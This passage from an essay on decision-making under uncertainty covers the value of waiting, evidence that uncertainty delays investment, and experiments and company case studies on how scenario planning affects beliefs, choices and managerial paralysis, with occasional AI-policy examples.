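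Deep uncertainty about how AI will develop complicates the argument for waiting. It means there is more to learn, but it also makes it harder to say that a year will settle anything.

Sometimes waiting can't produce the information. A government may not know how well inspections of AI companies work until it has inspected some, and a small pilot program can be the cheapest way to find out. Bernanke mentions learning by doing as a possible reason to invest despite uncertainty.

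Delay can also do irreversible damage. If attacks in the first year would destroy two thirds of what the network could protect, then r is one third, and waiting has no value even if the information is perfect. In other cases, the precaution can be undone. A company that holds back a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, for three months can still publish them afterwards, but it can't get the copies back once it has published them. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then favors the precaution, because publication, like building on the wilderness, is irreversible.

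People have little reason to wait before taking measures they can reverse. According to *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, uncertainty doesn't affect the timing of an investment that can be reversed. If the government could sell the network's equipment for half its cost when progress turned out slow, acting now would be worth 7.5, and waiting would be better only if r exceeded five sixths. With a full refund, waiting would never be better.

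Cheap preparation can be better than either acting now or just waiting. Suppose only half of the benefit would survive a year's delay. Waiting is then worth 2.5, compared with 5 for acting now. But if the government spends 1 now on designs and supplier contracts, it can build faster later and keep 90% of the benefit. Preparing and then waiting is worth 7.5, and if progress is slow, the government loses only 1.

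Many measures also come in different sizes. Graham-Tomasi shows that when each extra acre of development brings less benefit than the last, a planner who expects to learn more develops fewer acres at first, but still some. Economists have debated how far such results extend. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than people had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. For most planners, a wider range can be a reason to take a smaller first step.

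### Do people actually wait?

Companies seem to delay commitments when the future becomes less certain. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, Bloom (2009) identified 17 jumps in US stock market volatility between 1962 and 2008, including those after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. After a typical jump, industrial production fell by about 1% within four months, and it was rebounding from the seventh month. You would expect such a quick recovery if companies had postponed projects instead of canceling them. In Bloom's model, companies neither hire nor fire over some range of business conditions, and that range grows when uncertainty rises.

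But these events were also bad news. Although Bloom's estimates account for the level of the stock market, share prices may not capture everything managers feared.

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, measured uncertainty that comes from government by counting articles in ten US newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "Congress". To check the count, trained students read about 12,000 articles, and an index based on their judgments closely matched the one based on the computer's count.

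They then compared companies that depend on government contracts with companies that don't. Their index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. For a company that makes a quarter of its sales to the federal government, their estimates imply that this rise caused a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the typical 4.2%. They also imply a fall of 4.6 points in annual employment growth, more than its average of 3.4%. The estimated effect on sales was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which fits the idea that companies held back on commitments while business carried on.

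For the US economy as a whole, a rise in the index from its 2005–2006 level to its 2011–2012 level predicts a fall of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. Baker and colleagues caution that uncertainty could cause the decline, that bad news could raise uncertainty, which then makes things worse, or that the index could just reflect bad news that the other variables miss. When they added a survey of consumer confidence, the effect on production shrank by a third or a half, depending on the order in which they assumed the variables affect each other. The company comparisons are evidence that uncertainty has some effect, but they mostly cover businesses exposed to government.

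One way to deal with this problem is to study events that businesses didn't cause. In *Using Disasters to Estimate the Impact of Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Terry used natural disasters, terrorist attacks and political shocks across many countries, and found that higher uncertainty reduces growth in the short run.

The best evidence on causation comes from a randomized experiment in New Zealand. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions*, Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2022) surveyed managers at about 4,000 companies in 2021. Some heard professional forecasters' average forecast of economic growth, some heard how far apart the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts were, some heard both, and a control group heard nothing. The information made most managers less uncertain. About half of the companies answered again roughly six months later. Compared with its earlier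 plans, the average company that got information had about 2.5% more staff because of the fall in uncertainty, and was at least 8 percentage points more likely to have adopted new technology or opened new facilities.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the effect of a wider range, because it changed the range of futures that managers had in mind. But it mostly narrowed that range, and the survey was taken during the pandemic, when more than half of managers described the outlook as extremely uncertain. Small companies reacted much more than larger ones. Some reactions didn't look like waiting, since companies that were more uncertain cut prices and advertised more. They were also willing to pay more for forecasts, as the theory predicts.

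Spending on research and development barely changed in the experiment. One possible reason is that research itself keeps choices open. In a set of slides, Bloom lists "growth options" among the ways uncertainty can raise investment. A company that buys a small stake in a new technology can lose only what it paid, so a wider range of outcomes makes the stake more valuable.

US trade policy in 2025 provided another case. In the Atlanta Fed's *Uncertainty over trade policy will cut hiring and investment say business execs* (2025), executives estimated that policy uncertainty would reduce near-term investment by an average of 13% to 18%, depending on company size. More than 5% of companies planned to cut hiring by at least 90% until the main questions were settled. These are statements about plans, but in New Zealand managers' answers to hypothetical questions mostly matched what companies later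 did.

But companies didn't only wait. According to the Cato Institute's *Trade Policy Uncertainty and Supply Chain Disruptions*, US firms responded to the April 2025 tariff announcement by buying from countries with less uncertain tariffs, at higher cost. Even if negotiations later lowered tariffs, these firms had already changed where they bought.

None of this shows that the delays were wise. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* comes closest. It compares the timing of expansions at Canadian copper mines with the prices at which mines should expand under the theory, and finds a good match in both timing and size. But mine owners have a price they can watch every day and plenty of experience with it, which governments deciding about AI lack.

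### Telling justified waiting from paralysis

A decision-maker who defends a delay should be able to say what they expect to learn, when, and what would be lost by waiting. The information must also be able to change the decision. The students who paid to wait for an exam result didn't meet this condition, since most would have bought the holiday either way. A ministry that postpones the network "until the picture is clearer" hasn't given enough detail for anyone to judge whether the delay is justified.

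The ministry doesn't need exact numbers. It can work out that waiting a year is worthwhile only if at least two thirds of the benefit survives the delay, then ask its engineers whether that is plausible. The same questions apply to the waiting periods that some people have proposed for new AI models, starting with what testers could discover in that time.

Delaying a decision can also harm people other than those making it. Bloom suggests that a government may do better to act decisively and sometimes be wrong than to deliberate for so long that businesses stop investing. In November 2001, Congress was debating tax breaks for investment as a way to revive the economy, and Federal Reserve officials named that unfinished debate as a key uncertainty weakening the outlook for investment.

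Repeated delays are harder to judge. Suppose the network's benefit shrinks by a fifth each year, and every year the ministry expects to learn the pace of AI progress within twelve months. At the start, waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 5. A year later the information hasn't come, and waiting again is worth 4.6, while acting without the information is worth 2. Waiting is also worth more than acting in each of the next two years. By the fifth year, even if progress is fast, the network would prevent damage worth only 9.8 and cost 10, so it is no longer worth building.

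Each delay looked right on the ministry's own figures, but its forecast of when it would learn something was wrong every time. Waiting also became easier to justify. At the start, the ministry needed a 60% chance of learning in time, but a year later it needed only about 43%, because the first delay had already made acting less attractive. A ministry can protect itself by writing down when it expects an answer, lowering its confidence of learning in time if that date passes without one, and agreeing in advance on what observation will trigger the work.

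## What extra scenarios do to people's beliefs and choices

The ministry in the last example had a figure for everything, including its chance of learning the pace of AI progress in time. Real officials have to estimate such figures themselves, and working through scenarios can change their estimates as well as their choice. Researchers have rarely tested these effects. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students.

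### Confidence

Advocates recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence. Two of the three experiments tested this, with opposite results. In Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993), MBA students forecast figures such as profit margins and market shares for a strategic issue they chose, with a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, the students gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less confident. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to predict things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population five decades ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their predictions than a control group that read none.

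Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The experiments also measured different things. The width of a range shows how far off people think they could be, while confidence in a single figure may partly reflect how good their reasons feel. Someone who reads two vivid stories about crime in Chicago could easily widen their range and also feel better informed.

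### Three workshops on freight

Phadnis and colleagues then tested people who make such judgments for a living. They ran three one-day workshops at US transportation agencies that were each deciding what to build for the next 30 years. The agencies invited shippers, owners of trucking and rail companies, government planners and other people who knew the region.

A few days before each of the first two workshops, each expert filled out a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each of 15 or 16 investments, such as a highway or a rail line, and how sure they were. The researchers then sent each expert one scenario, assigned at random among experts from the same type of organization. At the workshop, everyone with the same scenario watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need. Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful.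 They answered the questionnaire again before lunch. In the afternoon, the groups watched the videos for all three or four scenarios, explained their votes to each other, and answered the questionnaire a third time.

At an ocean port, average confidence was 0.811 before the exercise and 0.814 after it, on a scale where 1 means certain, but 69.5% of the 285 judgments changed, either in the recommendation or in how sure the expert was. At a state transportation department, 55.1% of 343 judgments changed, again with no significant shift in overall confidence, though support for building fell from 80% of judgments to 73%.

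When experts changed their judgments, the changes mostly matched the scenario they had worked in. Among the port judgments that changed after one scenario, 63% became more favorable when the group had found the investment useful in that scenario, and 69% became less favorable when the group had found it wasteful. People who had started out certain changed only 37% of their judgments, compared with 71% for the port experts as a whole.

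There was no control group, because the agencies wanted to use every expert's advice. So we don't know how many answers would have changed after an ordinary planning meeting, or simply from asking the same question twice. The port questionnaire had seven levels of confidence, so answers could easily shift slightly without meaning anything. Random variation wouldn't explain why the changes matched the scenario, but the group vote might. An expert who had just joined colleagues in voting down a rail line may have wanted to stay consistent.

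The port and state workshops also allow a rough comparison of one scenario with several. After one scenario, 71.3% of judgments at the port and 55.8% at the state department differed from the expert's original answer. After all the scenarios, the figures were 69.5% and 55.1%. Two or three more scenarios didn't move the experts further from their original answers, although some may have moved away and come back. Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, one and then the rest, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly gave some people more scenarios than others would provide.

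The third workshop, at a federal agency, measured choices. Twenty-seven experts recommended one of four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors, for a total of 351 recommendations. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to only allocating money to that kind of infrastructure, the most flexible. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% before the exercise to 50% afterwards. The share for the next-to-most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%, and the share for the most flexible rose from 7% to 11%.

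A fall of 15 points is large, but there are two reasons for caution. The questionnaire told people how flexible each strategy was, so after a day of talking about uncertainty they may have guessed which answer the organizers hoped for. Also, 27 people giving 13 answers each provide much less evidence than 351 people giving one answer each. Still, the fall is in the direction that the theory of waiting predicts.

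Even so, half the recommendations were for specific projects. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have seen American infrastructure as too run-down to wait. If so, they kept their sense of urgency after considering the scenarios, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about paralysis.

### Why a longer list gets more belief

Earlier, a manager who weighted all scenarios equally made an oil disruption look likelier just by splitting it into three versions. People do this to a lesser degree even without a formula. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in 1994. According to their support theory, people judge how likely an event is from its description, and two descriptions of the same event can bring different amounts of evidence to mind.

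In the theory, each description A has support s(A), roughly how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). If you break A into parts, each part reminds you of things you wouldn't have thought of otherwise, so the parts together usually have more support than the whole: s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose "a serious AI accident in the next ten years" has a support of 20 in someone's mind and "no serious accident" has 80. They will say the chance of an accident is 20%. If they are then asked about a power-grid failure, a medical system that gives wrong doses and a market crash caused by trading programs, and these have supports of 12, 10 and 8, the total support for an accident is 30. Their estimate rises to 30/110, or 27%, only because the list of scenarios is longer.

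In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, people estimated that 58% of US deaths are from natural causes. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of over 90%. Splitting unnatural causes into parts also raised the estimate, from 32% to 53%, but the true figure was under 10%. A longer list therefore helps when people had underrated the category and hurts when they had overrated it, and with AI nobody can look up which is the case.

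Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found a related bias when people have to divide 100% among the items on a list. They argue that people start with equal shares and then adjust too little toward what they really think. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

This could change a decision. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress stalls, but reports a probability halfway between that and an equal split across the scenarios presented. With two scenarios, a stall and steady progress, an equal split gives a stall 50%, so the official reports 35%. If planners replace the stall with five versions of it, an equal split across the six scenarios gives a stall 83%, and the official reports 52%.

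In the earlier table, if steady progress is the only alternative to a stall, funding response capacity is better than doing nothing when the chance of a stall is below 50%. So the official would fund it with the short list but not with the long one, despite thinking a stall is unlikely in both cases.

Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) found a similar effect among experts on international relations. Experts asked to consider in detail the various ways the Cuban missile crisis could have ended in more violence gave violent endings more total probability than experts who judged them as a single possibility. The crisis is one of the most studied events in their field, so expertise alone doesn't protect people from this effect.

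Schoemaker thought the psychological benefit of scenarios might come from using one bias to counteract another. People tend to be overconfident about the future they expect, so they give too little credence to unwelcome alternatives. They also often find a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable (the conjunction fallacy). A detailed story about an unwelcome future can therefore offset their overconfidence, but only if the two errors are about the same size.

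### When open-minded experts did worse

Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked experts' political predictions over many years, describes his tests of scenario exercises in a chapter of his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In the book, "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily, were generally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big theory. The economist Bryan Caplan, summarizing the chapter on Econlib, calls it a fascinating exception to this pattern.

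Tetlock had experts imagine a range of futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, which at the time might have broken up. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The exercise also led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. Foxes judging their own specialty were hurt most, while hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

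Probabilities that add up to 158% are a mistake whatever happened to Canada, because they can't total more than 100%. The finding about accuracy is less secure because it comes from only two cases. Quebec's 1995 independence referendum failed by just over one percentage point. If it had passed, some of the experts who took the unusual scenarios seriously might have looked more accurate.

Dividing every probability by 1.58 would make them add up to 1, but it wouldn't fix the forecast. If an expert had described the breakup of Canada in six vivid versions and its survival in one dull sentence, the breakup would still get too large a share of the probability.

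Tetlock later helped run a much larger test, whose results favored scenarios. From 2011 to 2013, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that Tetlock's team ran inside the tournament. In the first year, the team randomly assigned volunteers to no training or to about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability. Some volunteers worked alone, some could see others' forecasts, and some worked in teams.

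The team measured accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Someone who says an event is 90% likely scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training. For people working alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month, the averages were:

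| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Scenario training helped mostly at the start, when people knew least about the question. In teams, it improved first-week scores from 0.42 to 0.36 (lower is better), but last-week scores were slightly worse with it, at 0.24 against 0.22. The effects were fairly small. By the last week, joining a team helped an untrained forecaster more than either kind of training helped someone working alone. The researchers kept only the most effective approaches for the second year and dropped scenario training, so nobody repeated that part of the experiment.

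These results don't really contradict the Canadian ones. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures and consider more possibilities, but it also warned them not to predict too much change and not to give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. *Better forecasting*, on Jason Collins's blog, reports that the training also taught people to work through a problem's assumptions, drivers, and best and worst cases. We can't tell how much of the gain came from imagining more futures and how much from being more careful with numbers.

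The advantage of probability training may not carry over to AI. The training mainly advised forecasters to look for similar past events and check how often each outcome occurred. That works well for elections and ceasefires, but people disagree about which past events resemble transformative AI, or whether any do. The tournament's questions also stayed open for 102 days on average, so forecasters learned fairly soon whether they had been right. People planning for the 2030s won't get feedback that quickly.

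Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining the two approaches by writing scenarios and then having people estimate how likely each one is. Adding up those estimates would have exposed the 158%.

### Scenarios, forecasts and the choice itself

People can hold better beliefs and still make the same choice, so it matters that a few researchers have looked at choices directly. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals to meet and a lot of uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large set of strategies. One version of the tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios and the other as forecasts. (In the plan for the project, the Center for Climate Systems Research's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, these were to be best-estimate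 probabilities.)

The two groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose robust ones. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to the worst futures.

This is encouraging for people who favor scenarios, since nobody had to tell the participants to be cautious. But whether it is an improvement depends on how reliable the forecasts are. With reliable forecasts, a manager who concentrated on the worst futures would give up some fish or income in a typical year to guard against something unlikely. Attention to the worst case seems more sensible when forecasts are unreliable, as they would be for AI. The experiment couldn't show whether scenarios make people put decisions off, because every participant had to recommend a strategy.

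Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) tested whether scenarios reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as lives saved instead of lives lost. Phadnis and colleagues report that scenarios reduced this bias in the student participants and raised the students' ratings of their own decisions. The effect on framing is the more useful finding, because people who have worked hard on a decision may well rate it highly whatever they chose.

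How planners produce scenarios also affects what people find them useful for. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) interviewed experts about traditionally written scenarios and scenarios that software picked from large numbers of simulated futures. The experts found the traditional ones easier to understand and better for working out what a problem involves. They thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were better for comparing options.

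In two experiments by the same team, people preferred scenarios that were more accurate and simpler, even when that meant merging several uncertain quantities into one. This held mainly when the merged quantities were similar in kind. People might accept merging the price of chips with the price of electricity, but probably not with public trust in government. The experiments measured preferences and usefulness, so they don't show whether either kind of scenario led to better decisions.

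### When looking for more alternatives backfires

Hindsight bias is the feeling that whatever happened was bound to happen. The usual remedy is to imagine ways things could have turned out differently. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that this remedy worked less well when people imagined more alternatives.

Participants in one study read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. Each then listed either 2 or 10 ways the other side could have won, and estimated how likely that outcome had been. People who listed 2 ways put it at 45%, and people who listed 10 put it at 24%. A control group, which didn't know the outcome and listed nothing, gave an average of 55%.

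In a second experiment, participants estimated the chance of the outcome they had read about:

| What participants did | Estimated chance of the reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Didn't know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, listed 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Knew it, listed 10 alternatives | 68% |

So the people who tried hardest to imagine a different ending were the most convinced that there couldn't have been one. Sanna and colleagues think this happened because the task felt hard. People who had to list ten alternatives rated the difficulty at about 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those who had to list two, and they managed fewer than nine on average. They seem to have concluded that because other endings were hard to think of, there probably weren't many. In an earlier study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people who had to recall twelve times they had been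 assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six.

Some follow-up experiments support this explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while thinking about alternative outcomes also rated the known outcome as more likely, as if they had taken the frown as a sign that the task was hard. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 backfired again, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. The same cause may explain Schoemaker's finding that people can end up with narrower ranges after inventing reasons for extreme outcomes.

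This seems to clash with support theory, in which a longer list makes its contents more believable. The likely difference is whether people are given the examples or have to invent them. When someone hands you a list of accidents, you find accidents a little more believable. If you have to invent the accidents yourself and run out after five, you may take that as a sign that accidents are rare. This would also explain why Tetlock's specialists inflated their probabilities so much, since people who know Canadian politics well can easily think of ways for Canada to fall apart. No experiment has directly compared the two situations, so this explanation is only a guess.

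The backfire effect may not be general either. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, looked for it in a practical task, in which 186 medical students diagnosed four fictional patients. Some wrote down their first impression, while others also suggested two or six alternative diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, before giving a final answer.

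Students who went with their first impression were right 47% of the time, compared with 42% for those asked for two alternatives and 41% for those asked for six, which isn't a significant difference. Asking for six alternatives didn't change their confidence in the original diagnosis any more or less than asking for two. But the students asked for six came up with only three on average, so this was a weak test of what a long list does.

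The right answer was somewhere on the list in 70% of cases with two alternatives and 72% with six, but the students often didn't pick it. When they changed their minds, they went from right to wrong 40 times and from wrong to right 30 times. Considering more possibilities gave the students better options to choose from but didn't improve their decisions. A planning team that adds a scenario without working out how to weigh it could easily have the same problem.

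Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people benefit from considering any alternative to the outcome they expect, not just its opposite, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*. One possible reason, discussed in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, is that people faced with two possibilities settle on a more moderate answer between them.

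### The number of scenarios

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to consider either a few or many scenarios about the future, then measured whether they still made a decision. Sanna and colleagues varied the number of alternatives, but for a war that was already over. Lambe and colleagues varied the number of diagnoses for a patient who already had one of them. The freight experts all saw one scenario first and then several.

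People who think more scenarios lead to paralysis sometimes cite research on choice overload. In the best-known study, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 24 jams or 6. Of the shoppers who stopped, 3% bought a jam when there were 24 and 30% bought one when there were 6. Later experiments often found no such effect, and when Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect was close to zero.

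Even if choice overload were reliable, it would be an effect of adding options. An extra scenario gives the shopper more information about what the same jams would be like, without adding another jam to buy or regret not buying. It could still cause trouble by increasing the work, since comparing three options takes twelve judgments in four scenarios and twenty-four in eight. Researchers would have to test that problem of too much information separately. Scenario exercises also tend to produce new options, because each future suggests its own response, and those options could cause choice overload.

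A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give people three, six or twelve scenarios and the same short list of options, including postponing the decision for a known penalty. They could then count how many people in each group postpone when the penalty outweighs the benefit of waiting.

Most of the existing studies could not have detected paralysis. In the freight workshops, the port's questionnaire required a yes or no answer. The state department's questionnaire allowed "do not know", but the analysis of confidence used only the cases where the expert had answered yes or no both times, so it left out anyone whom the scenarios had moved from "yes" to "do not know".

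Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, asked about paralysis directly. They had 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students choose between two product concepts within ten minutes. Everyone then repeated the task with two new concepts, but this time some participants also saw how each concept would perform in two future scenarios. After each round, participants rated statements about their own decision, including one that they had suffered "paralysis by analysis" because they decided too slowly.

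The two groups' answers to that statement differed by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, which was far from significant. People who saw scenarios reported slight improvements on most other measures, such as considering uncertainty, but none of those was significant either. Only looking at alternative solutions got slightly worse, perhaps because they had more to read in the same ten minutes. With 47 participants and only two extra scenarios, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and its ten-minute limit meant it could not show whether scenarios delay decisions for months.

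## Why some management teams freeze and others act

Most of the experiments on individuals made people choose within minutes or hours. A management team can put off a decision for years, so companies are a better place to look for paralysis. A few researchers who ran scenario exercises for companies have published detailed accounts of exercises that failed, which they explain with a theory about stress.

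### Four questions

The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann set out their conflict theory of decision making in the 1970s. They were interested in decisions where every available course could lead to serious losses. People in that position hesitate, change their minds and feel acute stress, and how they cope depends on their answers to four questions. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008), in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, apply the questions to company strategy:

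| Question | If the answer is no | If the answer is maybe or yes |
|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if we don't change? | The team carries on, with little stress | Go to the next question |
| Are the risks serious if we do change? | The team switches, with little stress | Go to the next question |
| Is it realistic to hope for a better solution? | Defensive avoidance | Go to the next question |
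| Is there enough time to search and deliberate? | A panicky search under severe stress | A careful search under moderate stress |

Suppose an AI company's tests suggest that its next model could help people carry out cyberattacks. If the managers think the danger is slight, they release the model on schedule. If they think it's serious but that a delay would do the company little harm, they delay. They face a conflict when they think the danger is serious and also fear that a delay would lose them their customers.

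If the managers then see hope of a better solution, such as releasing the model only to vetted users at first, and have a few months to work it out, the theory predicts a careful search. If they see hope but the release is next week, it predicts a panicked search. If they see no hope of a better solution, it predicts defensive avoidance, which means putting the decision off, passing it to someone else or exaggerating the merits of the present course.

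Defensive avoidance reduces stress, so managers who avoid a problem this way have less reason to look at it again. Janis and Mann's model also implies that people don't notice they are avoiding it.

### Beta Co

Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, describe a largely unsuccessful scenario exercise with the senior managers of a company they call Beta Co. The company depended on one main product, which new technology threatened to replace. The managers knew they needed other sources of income, but changing looked dangerous too. A recent experimental venture had gone slowly, and one manager called the team "talented amateurs" in the areas it might move into.

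When the researchers interviewed all nine managers before the exercise, they already found all three forms of avoidance. Some managers said the decision to diversify belonged to the board of directors. Several thought the product had another ten or even twenty years. One, hired to help Beta Co diversify, suggested that diversification might be unnecessary if the company came to dominate its existing market.

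The managers then built their scenarios and concluded that new technologies were certain to replace the product eventually. None of the alternative strategies they devised worked across the range of futures, so the company carried on as before.

Hodgkinson and Wright blame the managers' defensive avoidance, which they think the chief executive amplified. O'Keefe and Wright (2010), in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, add that she had a strong need for control and that the exercise undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future. Wright and colleagues think the scenarios reopened a problem that the managers had found ways to live with.

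The managers required any alternative to work in every scenario, yet they kept the existing strategy, which would eventually fail in all of them. This resembles the unanimity rule. If they had compared worst cases, they might still have kept the old product, but they would have had to weigh its decline against the risks of diversifying.

Some of the delay may have been sensible, because waiting another year might have done little harm if the product had ten good years left. But the managers disagreed about how long they had, and in the published quotations they don't mention anything they expected to learn by waiting.

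### The whisky bottler

Wright and colleagues compare Beta Co with CBC Co., a Glasgow company that blended and bottled whisky. Its managers wanted to bottle 25% more and thought they were in a good position, although the company depended on two big brands.

At one workshop, the researchers brought in an outsider to question the managers' assumptions. The managers came to see that their company was carrying other companies' risks. It paid for large stocks of bottles, labels and caps, and rearranged production whenever a customer placed a late order. The managers had considered this flexibility their main advantage. "I am depressed, we are being stuffed by our customers," one of them said. When they built scenarios, they also traced how distributors were gaining power over producers.

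In response, the managers proposed that the company run the supply chain for its whole parent group and let customers track orders in real time. About eighteen months later, a director reported that the company had made this change. The managers had come up with a new option during the exercise, which Beta Co's managers had failed to do.

Wright and colleagues count the exercise as a success because the company changed its strategy. They say the change appears likely to improve the company's chances of survival, but they report no results.

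*Rigidities of imagination in scenario planning* (2020) contains many of the same quotations, including the one about being stuffed, so it is probably a new analysis of the same exercise at a Scotch whisky company rather than a second success. It adds that only 5% of the managers' remarks in the early interviews concerned possible threats. When they learned this, one manager wondered whether the low share was healthy and another whether it was complacency.

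### Could the interviews have predicted the outcomes?

Before both exercises, the researchers asked each manager the same seven questions, about topics such as good and bad futures and the major decisions ahead. They later picked out the remarks that seemed relevant to conflict theory and sorted them into categories.

| What the remark indicated | Beta Co | Whisky bottler |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the present strategy is risky | 12% | 23% |
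| Keeping it is not risky | 0% | 40% |
| Changing it is risky | 10% | 0% |
| A better strategy is a realistic hope | 0% | 10% |
| A better strategy is not a realistic hope | 16% | 1% |
| Putting off the choice | 16% | 2% |
| Passing the choice to others | 6% | 7% |
| Talking up the present strategy | 11% | 4% |
| Weak use of information or weak planning | 29% | 13% |

Wright and colleagues argue that anyone running a scenario exercise could use such interviews to tell whether a team is ready. Beta Co's managers saw danger on both sides and no way out. The bottler's managers hadn't yet recognized a dilemma and thought they could do better.

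The idea is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The bottler's percentages are shares of 84 remarks that the researchers selected from 576, so the 2% for putting off the choice is two remarks. The people who sorted the remarks had run the exercise and knew how it had ended. Two research assistants looked for remarks the researchers had missed, but they weren't asked to assign categories, so they didn't check the sorting.

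Wright and colleagues printed all 84 remarks, and some of their sorting is doubtful. One manager said a main customer could be taken over and send its bottling elsewhere, though a takeover by the parent group could bring in business the same way. The researchers counted this as a sign that the present strategy wasn't risky. Another manager's remark about seeking more business in a stagnant market appears twice in the same category.

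Managers at the two companies passed responsibility to others about equally often. Wright and colleagues point out that the bottler's parent company may have controlled the big decisions. Beta Co's board may have done so too, in which case some of what the researchers call buck-passing was just an accurate description of who was in charge.

The bottler doesn't fit the theory neatly either. None of its managers' remarks suggested that changing strategy would be risky, so under the theory they should have switched with little stress or searching. Wright and colleagues describe the outcome both as this kind of easy change and as a careful, vigilant response, which are different patterns in the theory. If either pattern counts as a fit, the case is a poor test of the theory.

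### A chief executive who wouldn't change course

O'Keefe and Wright describe a case in which the freeze began before anyone had built a scenario. In early 2005, a company they call Alpha-a, which made electronic control units for specialized engines, planned to expand its capacity from about 20,000 units a year to 100,000. The expansion would be the largest investment in its parent company's thirty-year history, and it relied heavily on one customer's forecasts. At the end of 2004, that customer expected to need 5,000 units a month in 2006. By August 2005, it had cut that forecast to 2,700, and Alpha-a turned to scenarios to decide how far to expand.

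The researchers interviewed six directors, and all but the chief executive thought the expansion was risky. In October they circulated a 22-page report of anonymous quotations so the directors could see where they disagreed. The chief executive and the managing, finance and engineering directors then dropped out.

O'Keefe and Wright think the directors realized that the exercise would call the whole strategy into question, including the sale of the parent company's most profitable division. Some also feared for their jobs. Each could now see that others shared their doubts, but they withdrew instead of joining forces.

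The strategy director and the chief technology officer stayed and helped build four scenarios. The expansion looked fragile in these scenarios, and other options did better. But by the time the scenarios circulated in early 2006, the finance and strategy directors had left, and the company had effectively demoted the technology officer and the engineering director.

The strategy didn't change. Later the customer refused to commit to a contract and said it wanted no more units, though it eventually placed some limited orders. The company halted the expansion, losing about $7 million in deposits on equipment, and the chief executive resigned.

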